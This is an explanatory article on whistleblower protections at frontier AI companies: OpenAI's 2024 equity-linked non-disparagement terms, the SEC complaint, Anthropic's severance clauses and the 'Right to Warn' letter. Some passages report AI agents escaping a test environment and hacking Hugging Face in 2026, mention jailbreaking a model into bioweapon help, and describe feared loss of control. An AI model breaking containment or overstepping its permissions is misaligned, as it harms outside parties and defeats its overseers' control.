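# Whistleblower policies and employee disclosure rights at frontier AI companies, and their effect on attention to safety

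## Why AI employees had little legal protection when they warned of danger

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Since 2024 it has been a recurring issue at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their employees have signed open letters, complained to regulators and resigned in public over what they saw as neglect of safety. Their risk depended on the contracts they had signed, their employer's policies and the law of the state where they worked.

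In 2024, when the first of these disputes became public, American law gave an AI employee in California fairly strong protection against dismissal for telling the authorities that the company was breaking the law. It gave very little protection to an employee who told them that the company was doing something dangerous but legal, and almost no law at that time governed how a company should build or test an advanced model.

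### Evidence that stays inside the company

Most of what anyone knows about an unreleased AI model comes from tests its developer runs on its own computers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this a central point of their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies knew much that outsiders did not about what their systems could do and how well the safeguards worked, but had only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell civil society.

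Governments can also learn of dangers without whistleblowers, through safety evaluations before release, outside audits and incident reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observed that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory and was unlikely to do so soon. (Both write for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group that favours new whistleblower legislation.) Voluntary outside checks do not fully close the gap. Third-party evaluators, such as METR, are outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety practices, and they depend on staff who are willing to talk. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), employees with confidentiality agreements may hold back even from reviewers the company has invited in.

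A model can also do harm before its release, while only the developer is using it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) gives this as a reason why insiders are vital. Events at OpenAI the following year supported this point. Around late May 2026, an internal team saw AI agents reach the internet without permission, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). The public learned of this on 26 August, from the company's own technical report, after the agents had broken into another company's systems. But legal protection for whistleblowers helps only when someone inside recognises the danger, and the on-call staff who examined a related alert on 27 June decided that the test could continue.

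Whistleblowers are nearly always employees of the organisation at fault. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) puts the share at 90% or more of cases. The sample is small and can include only disclosures that came to light, but the figure fits the fact that outsiders rarely have anything to disclose.

### Four kinds of speech

An engineer who believes that her company cut short an important safety test could raise her concern in several ways, and her legal position would be very different in each case. She might report it internally to her manager or the head of safety, or write to a regulator or the state attorney general. She might leak confidential information by giving the test records to a journalist or an outside research group. Or she might post on social media that the company is moving too fast, which is an opinion that reveals no secret.

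In all four cases the starting point is at-will employment. Under section 2922 of the California Labor Code, which Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024) reproduces, either side may end a job at will if it has no fixed term, on notice to the other. An employer needs no good reason to dismiss someone, but may not do so for a reason that a statute or a court has ruled out. Whistleblower law consists largely of such exceptions. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm that an employer imposes because someone made a disclosure.

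Voicing an opinion in public is in some respects the least protected of the four, even though it reveals nothing confidential. The free-speech clause of the US Constitution restrains the government, not private employers, and the main whistleblower statutes protect only reports to particular recipients, which do not include the general public. An older California rule, in sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code, bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control an employee's political activity. A researcher who campaigns for an AI safety bill has a fair argument under that rule, though one who simply says that a product is unsafe probably has a weaker one.

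### Silence agreements and vested equity

Contracts narrow the options further. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids someone to reveal confidential information. NDAs protect real business interests, and GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes them as common across numerous industries. They mainly restrict leaks, though broad wording can make them appear to forbid reports to regulators as well. A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticise a company, even using only public information, so it covers the engineer's social media post.

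Neither kind of contract is always enforceable. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has a rule against agreements that impede reports to it. But few people turn down a job over a confidentiality clause, and employees who have signed one must decide whether to speak before any court has ruled. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that an NDA can be a powerful deterrent even when a judge might well strike it down.

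Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for the silence of people who have not been punished but fear they will be. Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that fear of retaliation discourages disclosure, and one said that blacklisting, which can shut a person out of a whole field, is a greater harm than trouble with the current employer. Blacklisting is a plausible risk in an industry with a handful of leading companies. GAO chose its interviewees by judgement rather than at random, so its report is good evidence that practitioners recognise the effect but does not show how large it is.

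Pay in the form of equity adds to the pressure. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, which vest once the employee has earned them, usually by staying for a set period. Even after equity has vested, employees of a company without a stock-market listing often cannot sell it without the company's cooperation, and the terms may give the company power over it. OpenAI used such power until the press exposed it in May 2024. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, put at risk equity worth about $1.7 million according to Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, or nearly $2 million according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Current staff who are dismissed may also lose equity that has not yet vested, which at a fast-growing firm can be worth more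 than their salary.

### The law as it stood in 2024

The relevant statute for most frontier AI staff was section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, because most of the companies have their headquarters in California. According to the text on FindLaw, it forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses information to a public authority such as a regulator or the police, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also forbids company policies that prevent such disclosures. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. This test protects an honest and reasonable report even if it proves mistaken.

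The California statute covered internal reports and reports to regulators if they concerned a breach of law. It did not mention the press, outside research groups or the public. It also left employers free to enforce the confidentiality of trade secrets and to act against employees who violated it. That exception could matter a good deal at a company whose test results and training methods are among its most valuable property.

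An employee who won a case could get remedies including reinstatement and lost wages, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. The statute also provides for attorney's fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee. The penalty alone looks small compared with equity worth more than a million dollars.

Federal law protected private-sector workers industry by industry. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, enforces more than twenty whistleblower statutes, which OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) sets side by side. Three of them are the usual models for AI:

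- In finance, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies, and of their contractors, who report suspected securities fraud or violations of SEC rules.
- In nuclear power, the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of licensed operators and their contractors who report violations of nuclear safety law.
- In aviation, a statute known as AIR21 protects employees of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers who report violations of federal air safety rules.

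According to the Department of Labor's *Employment Law Guide*, all three cover complaints inside the company as well as outside it. None was written for AI, but an AI employee could sometimes use one. Staff at Google and Meta, which had listed shares, could use Sarbanes-Oxley if they suspected that the company was deceiving its shareholders. Luskin adds in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform, can protect AI employees when a listed or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or seeking investors. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, had no listed shares in 2024. The general workplace-safety statute applied to private employers of every kind, but it concerns hazards to workers and gives them only 30 days to complain.

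Like California's law, the nuclear and aviation statutes mainly protect reports of violations. They cover more warnings because regulators in those industries have written detailed safety rules, so a serious danger in a reactor or an aircraft usually also breaches a regulation. AI had no comparable rules, so a law of the same design would protect far fewer warnings from AI employees.

The remaining protection was a federal immunity from trade-secret claims, in force since 2016. Under section 1833 of GovInfo's *Title 18*, nobody is liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, but an employer that doesn't loses only the chance to win extra damages and attorney's fees if it later sues the employee.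 The immunity does not cover leaks to a newspaper. A leaker would more likely face a civil suit than prison, because the federal crime of trade-secret theft requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. The immunity also does not protect employees from being fired, so they must rely on another law for that.

### A danger that breaks no law

LawAI offers an example of a case these rules missed. A company's internal tests show that its model, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), is extremely effective at helping someone make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government.

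In 2024 no American statute plainly forbade that release. Section 1102.5 would not protect her unless she had reasonable cause to think the company was breaking some other law. The trade-secret immunity would fail for the same reason, so the company could sue her for disclosing the test results that made her warning credible. If the company fired her, she could still claim in court that the dismissal violated public policy, a protection judges have developed case by case. Gantt thinks such a claim might succeed. But the outcome is hard to predict even with a lawyer's help, and she would need to know it before deciding whether to risk her career.

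The gap in protection is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because a reasonable belief that the law was broken does not require certainty. A careful lawyer may find a law that the company has arguably broken, particularly if it has also misdescribed its test results. Bullock and Arnold consider a case in which a company releases a model capable of devastating cyberattacks and publicly misstates its safety findings. They think an enterprising prosecutor might bring charges successfully after a disaster, but that the illegality would be highly uncertain before one. That seems right, and it leaves employees' protection uncertain when a warning would be useful.

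If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers, and a public account of a dangerous capability might help others reproduce it. These are serious objections to protecting leaks, but they apply much less to a confidential report to an official whose office can keep secrets.

Legislators had already solved a similar problem elsewhere. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law, and railway workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions. Most states protect only reports of violations, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception. Illinois has since extended protection to reports of danger by its own workforce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that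 US law generally protects public-sector whistleblowers better than private-sector ones. Private companies build most frontier models, so the people with the most to report about advanced AI mostly worked under the weaker rules.

### Safety salience and the July 2026 boundary

The effect of these gaps on safety is hard to observe directly, because nobody can count the warnings that employees decided not to give. The effect of the warnings they did give is easier to trace, at least in part, through safety salience, meaning how much attention AI safety gets from company staff and leaders, lawmakers, the press and the public. Signs of salience include bills, hearings, news coverage and changes in company policy. A disclosure may raise salience without improving safety, for example if it gets a week of news coverage but the company doesn't change its testing. It may also lead to a safety improvement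 that the press doesn't report.

A warning is most useful before the systems it concerns can do serious damage. July 2026 is a reasonable working boundary between the periods before and after advanced capabilities. That month, AI agents caused the first widely known break-out when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was a research model it had kept for internal use.

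The boundary is rough, because capabilities had been growing for years and OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since the spring. Public attention was also rising before the break-out. In June the US president ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their release, and Anthropic withdrew two models over security concerns. Earlier disclosures by employees may be one reason for the greater interest in AI safety in the second half of 2026, but there were several others.

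## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the securities regulator

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a frontier AI company buying the silence of former staff. From 2019 its documents allowed it to cancel equity that employees had already earned if they left without signing a release. The release forbade them for life to criticise the company or to reveal that they had agreed not to. The journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Five days later she published a second article in Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

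### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI's staff held their equity as units. An employee who resigned received a separation letter and a general release, which is ordinarily a promise not to sue an employer over anything that happened during the job. Under the separation letter that Vox published, someone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them.

Besides promising not to sue, anyone who signed OpenAI's release agreed never to disparage the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) reproduces a clause that required the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Another clause prohibited interference with OpenAI's business, which some readers took to rule out anything that might hurt the company commercially. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was meant only to stop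 people from taking business relationships with them when they left.

A contract normally binds someone only if they get something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Companies that want a departing employee's silence often pay severance for it. The only consideration OpenAI offered was equity that the employee had already earned.

The secrecy clause did as much damage as the ban on criticism. Former employees who had signed could not criticise OpenAI or explain why they were silent. Journalists and lawmakers therefore couldn't tell whether someone who had left quietly was content or was barred from criticising the company.

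The company also gave people little time. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, although the separation letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, an OpenAI representative insisted on the seven days. A second employee, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was following the rules. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, a commentary on the leaked papers, observed that OpenAI extended the deadline when people pushed back. But an employee facing the deadline for the first time had no way of knowing that.

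One former employee refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him a new version with a different threat: if he did not sign, he could keep his units but could not take part in future tender offers, which are organised sales in which investors buy shares from current and former staff. These sales were the only realistic way to turn OpenAI units into money, but the company could exclude him and still truthfully say that it had not taken anything back.

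Both threats rested on the founding documents of the holding company that managed staff equity. According to Vox and to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), these gave OpenAI several powers over people who had left:

- It could cancel the vested units of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days.
- It could reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it had dismissed.
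- It could decide who took part in tender offers.
- It could buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value".

Former employees told CNBC that whenever they received units, they had to declare on a tax form that the fair market value was $0. This made people worry about OpenAI's power to buy back units, and the former employees asked the company whether it could take their equity for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

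Lawyers disagreed about how unusual these terms were. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI was being aggressive, but that private companies generally have wide discretion over repurchasing their equity. Someone who drafts such agreements for a living told Mowshowitz that people who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause. But that person also thought seven days was far too short, and that a "release of claims" could not fairly become a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI seems to have combined some fairly common terms with two uncommon ones, the threat to vested equity and the very short deadline.

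### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and had resigned by 18 April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans. His equity was worth about $2 million according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, and made up 85% of his family's net worth according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary from May 2024.

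If he signed, he would keep the units and could probably sell them in a later tender offer, but he could never again criticise OpenAI in public or explain why he couldn't. If he refused, he might lose nearly everything his family owned, but he would be free to state opinions and discuss public information. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined would still cover the company's secrets.

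Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said at the time that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. Few people would give up 85% of their wealth for that, and most of his colleagues signed. Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, wrote in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

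Mowshowitz wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. Nobody outside the company could check this, and OpenAI itself referred to "people" who had not signed. But the reporting suggests that refusals were very rare. The secrecy clause worked only while they stayed rare, because a single former employee who was free to talk could reveal the whole arrangement. Piper's first article included Kokotajlo's public account of his choice.

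He probably kept his units. Piper's first article said he had to surrender them, but if he left on 18 April, the 60 days would have run until 17 June. OpenAI promised on 23 May, before that deadline, not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It may never have had to decide whether to carry out its threat against him. The threat was still harmful, because it had worked on Hilton and others without OpenAI ever cancelling a unit.

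### What OpenAI's leaders knew

In OpenAI's first public response after Piper's article appeared, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

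The next day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said that OpenAI had never used it, and apologised. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

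The documents in Piper's second article made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter requiring departing employees to sign a release or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents on 10 April 2023, and they contained the powers to cancel equity and block sales. Vox asked how those clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused but did not directly answer.

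Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature is strong evidence that he was responsible for the terms but weaker evidence that he knew about them, because some chief executives sign long legal documents prepared by their lawyers without reading every clause. Mowshowitz still found it implausible that Altman didn't know, because terms this unusual do not normally enter a company's papers unless someone senior asks for them.

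There is better evidence about what OpenAI did after it noticed the problem. According to Mowshowitz, the company claimed to have found the problem in February 2024, earlier than the date in Kwon's message, and to have begun updating its exit papers in April. Yet Lightcap signed exit papers with the old kind of language as late as 29 April. Whichever date is correct, OpenAI kept using the terms after its own staff had identified them as a problem, and withdrew them only after the press reported them.

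### The release of former staff

On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", according to the text CNBC published. It also said it would not enforce any non-disparagement terms they had signed, or any non-solicitation terms, which forbid recruiting former colleagues or approaching clients. The company promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

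This was a large concession, but it did not cover everyone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. The exception was for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Mowshowitz suggested that senior people were the most likely to have negotiated such agreements, so some of those who knew most may have remained bound.

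Outsiders also had trouble checking who had received the message. People still bound by the secrecy clause could not say so, so a former employee's silence was ambiguous even after the announcement. A handful of people publicly confirmed that they had heard from the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a workaround borrowed from internet companies that publish a statement that they have received no secret government order and remove it if one arrives. Former staff who were free to speak would say so, and readers could draw conclusions about those who did not.

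Even people whom OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements were not always sure they could mention those agreements. One of them explained in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the company's message lifted the ban on criticism but did not clearly lift the ban on acknowledging the agreement. This person said nothing in public until the human resources department gave permission, and wondered whether others were holding back for the same reason. The commenter admitted to having perhaps been unusually cautious, though caution is to be expected from people whose savings were recently threatened.

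Mowshowitz also doubted that the message was legally binding, since OpenAI had received nothing in exchange for its promise and had not signed new agreements. This seems the weakest of the doubts, because a company that has told its former staff and the press that it will not enforce a clause would find it very hard to persuade a court to enforce it later. By the end of July, OpenAI had also told senators that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees.

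### The power to block share sales

Some former employees noticed immediately that the May message did not mention tender offers. One wrote to the company in late May to ask whether it would exclude anyone from a sale "under any circumstances", and if so, under which ones. Another, who resigned in early June, told Altman in a company-wide chat channel that the leadership's responses had completely broken his trust. OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price in the past, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed.

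OpenAI gave former employees worse terms for selling their equity than current employees, though the price may have been the same. In at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity, while former employees could sell only $2 million, usually months later. Under those limits, an employee with $8 million in vested units could sell everything in one round, but after resigning she would need four, and OpenAI aimed to hold about one a year. Former employees who had joined a competitor were excluded from the official offers and sold through separate transactions. OpenAI said this was because it had a legal duty to share certain information, which could include confidential financial data, with everyone in the same offer.

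Later in June OpenAI dropped most of these rules, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people at competitors could join the official offers. The company also promised not to enforce any clause that forced people to sell at fair market value. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. The document did not mention the "donation rounds" in which staff could give equity to charity with a tax benefit, and from which OpenAI could exclude former employees.

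OpenAI seems to have followed the new policy in practice. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened its rules for a later share sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank, after criticism of how earlier sales had treated former staff. But former employees still depend on the company for the chance to sell. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just founded a company. His vested equity was still locked up, made up a huge proportion of his net worth, and was causing him stress. Nothing in the interview suggests that OpenAI was treating him badly because of his opinions, but his position shows why a former employee might hesitate to annoy the company even when no contract forbids it.

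### Anthropic's severance agreements

At least one other frontier AI company had hidden non-disparagement terms. At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. An Anthropic employee replied that they had just reread their own contract and found no such terms. Another participant pointed out that this proved little, because OpenAI's staff had not seen their non-disparagement clause until they left.

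Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then confirmed part of the claim. He wrote that the company had by default put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that former staff who had signed such terms were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

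A leaver who refused OpenAI's release risked losing equity she had already earned, whereas someone who refuses a severance agreement gives up extra money. But the effect on outsiders was similar while Anthropic's restriction lasted, since some former employees could not criticise the company and may have thought they could not disclose the restriction. Anthropic began removing it two weeks after Piper's first article, which suggests that the reporting on OpenAI influenced the decision, although McCandlish did not say that it had.

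### The complaint to the SEC

By July 2024 OpenAI had withdrawn the terms that caused the scandal, but some of its insiders also wanted a legal finding. On 1 July lawyers for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, about a formal complaint they had filed with the agency. The Washington Post (2024) made the letter public on 13 July. The whistleblowers had given a copy to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, whose office passed it on, according to AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

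The lawyers made four allegations about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's prior consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations of securities law.
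- Staff had to give up the financial rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The legal basis for the complaint was the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits any action to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule therefore applies to a contract's wording as well as to how a company uses the contract.

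If the allegations were correct, an OpenAI engineer who believed that the company had misled investors about its safety testing would have needed OpenAI's permission to send the evidence to the SEC. Asking for it would have revealed who was complaining and roughly what about. She would also have given up a possible reward. When sanctions exceed $1 million, the SEC can pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). If her evidence led to a $10 million penalty, she could receive $1 million to $3 million. That is about the value of the equity Kokotajlo put at risk, so a waiver would remove a payment large enough to make up for such a loss.

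The SEC had already punished other companies for similar terms. In its first case under the rule, the engineering firm KBR agreed to pay $130,000 (SEC, *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements*, 2015). KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it might discipline or dismiss them for discussing the matter with outsiders without its legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no instance in which KBR had stopped anyone from coming forward, but it considered the potential chilling effect enough to bring the case.

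In September 2023 Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, agreed to pay $225,000 over separation agreements that had required some departing employees to waive whistleblower rewards (SEC, 2023). Monolith was privately held, so OpenAI could not expect its own lack of listed shares to exempt it from the rule. The SEC took into account that Monolith had notified former employees that the waiver did not limit their rights. OpenAI's corrections in May and July might likewise have reduced a penalty, but if the allegations were true, it would still have violated the rule before making them.

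These precedents closely match the allegations about prior consent and waived rewards. Each penalty was far smaller than one researcher's equity, so a similar one would have had little financial effect on OpenAI, which was valued at more than $80 billion. An enforcement action would have mattered mainly because it would have made a formal finding and warned other AI companies.

The complaint had a narrower legal basis than some of the coverage implied. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), published by the whistleblowers' lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, argues that the contracts stopped employees from raising concerns about AI safety with federal regulators. But Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law, so it would cover a warning about a dangerous model only if the company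 might also have misled investors or broken securities law in some other way. The complaint's strength was that the SEC could have acted on the contracts alone, without judging whether any model was safe.

### OpenAI's reply and the letters from Congress

In response to the press reports, OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Members of Congress asked for more detail.

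On 22 July, five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman a letter with twelve questions about safety and employment (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would remove any other provision that could penalise staff for raising concerns in public, for example by excluding them from tender offers.

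In his reply of 31 July, Kwon wrote that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He said it had told staff this in May and July and had updated the relevant documents. He also told the senators about an anonymous hotline for staff, the "Integrity Line", introduced in March 2024, and a handbook that banned retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. On the removal of other penalties, Kwon only repeated that OpenAI would not cancel vested equity. He did not mention tender offers, although the company had told staff about more generous rules for these a month earlier.

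Grassley wrote to Altman separately on 1 August, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had changed the restrictive wording and requested copies of the new agreements. He asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. He also asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that period, and how they had ended. The question about permission was a good test of the complaint, because any requests would show that staff believed they needed consent. If there were none, the result would be harder to interpret, since employees might have felt free to report without permission or been afraid to ask for it.

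A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, followed up on the promises in Kwon's reply in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2024). They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used it. They also asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. They were right to ask this, because a handbook that permits disclosure gives limited comfort to someone whose signed agreement forbids it, unless the company has clearly stated which one prevails.

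Warren and Trahan observed that OpenAI's employees appeared to have raised safety concerns publicly only after a product was already on sale. The exit agreements are one plausible reason, because they kept former employees quiet. They cannot be the only reason, since current employees had not yet signed them and ordinary confidentiality rules would still have covered an unreleased model.

### No public enforcement

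No SEC action against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known. The agency usually investigates in private and often closes a case without an announcement, so its silence does not mean it judged the contracts lawful.

By March 2026, the SEC was also placing less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17 than in 2024, according to Debevoise. It awarded whistleblowers $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall from previous years, which Debevoise attributed partly to closer scrutiny of their claims. But the SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

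Within a week of Piper's first article, press coverage and pressure from OpenAI's staff had led the company to change the contracts. The changes were promises that employees had to trust the company to keep. An SEC settlement could have turned some of them into an order, and OpenAI could have faced further penalties if it used such terms again.

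## The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They called on every company developing advanced AI to let its staff raise concerns about risk with outsiders, and not to punish staff who published confidential information after other routes had failed. This was a much broader freedom to speak than OpenAI had offered twelve days earlier, when it promised not to enforce most of its non-disparagement agreements.

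### The signatories

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of the former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories, who both gave their names, were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

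Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the group, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers. After Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig offered Kokotajlo free legal help. Gazetteer SF reported that Kokotajlo then recommended Lessig to others who felt the same way. Lessig had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook.

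In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it telling that no current OpenAI employee signed openly, but he noted that the signatories were a small percentage of the company's past and present staff. The anonymity fits a fear of retaliation, though it doesn't show how many colleagues agreed with the signatories. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers. He signed partly to make clear that the demands applied to every frontier AI company, not only OpenAI.

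### The argument for a right to warn

The signatories believed the risks of AI ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction. They noted that AI companies and governments had also acknowledged such risks. They hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could reduce the dangers, but did not trust the companies to manage this alone, because the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

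The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would solve the problem. They were probably thinking of arrangements such as OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned five days later.

The signatories concluded that, until governments oversaw the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, because the companies had to share so little of what they knew. But confidentiality agreements allowed employees to complain only to the company that might be at fault, and whistleblower law mostly covered illegal acts.

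Hilton gave an example in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced. OpenAI had published a Preparedness Framework, its procedure for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Hilton thought it was well drafted, but that commercial pressure might leave the responsible teams too little time to test properly. An employee who noticed this could tell only the company, and the public would still believe OpenAI was keeping its promise. This may be the strongest argument for the letter, because even someone who thinks talk of extinction is overblown can accept it.

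The signatories made clear that their argument depends on government oversight being weak. If regulators could inspect test records and question staff in confidence, employees would have less reason to take their concerns to the public.

### What the four principles would require

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. They kept these short, and Saunders explained them with examples from an imaginary company in a separate essay, Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Each principle covers different information:

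| Principle | Information covered | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism | Opinions and public information | Anyone |
| An anonymous channel | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation |
| A culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public, as well as the recipients above |
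| No retaliation for disclosure as a last resort | Any confidential information related to a concern | The public, once other processes have failed |

To end bans on criticism, a company would have to remove non-disparagement clauses that cover risk, stop enforcing old ones and leave critics' vested equity alone. This is probably the easiest of the four commitments for a company to meet, but its benefits are also limited. Beth Barnes of METR, who had signed OpenAI's release, thought other pressures did more to restrain criticism. She cited confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power, for example to stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues.

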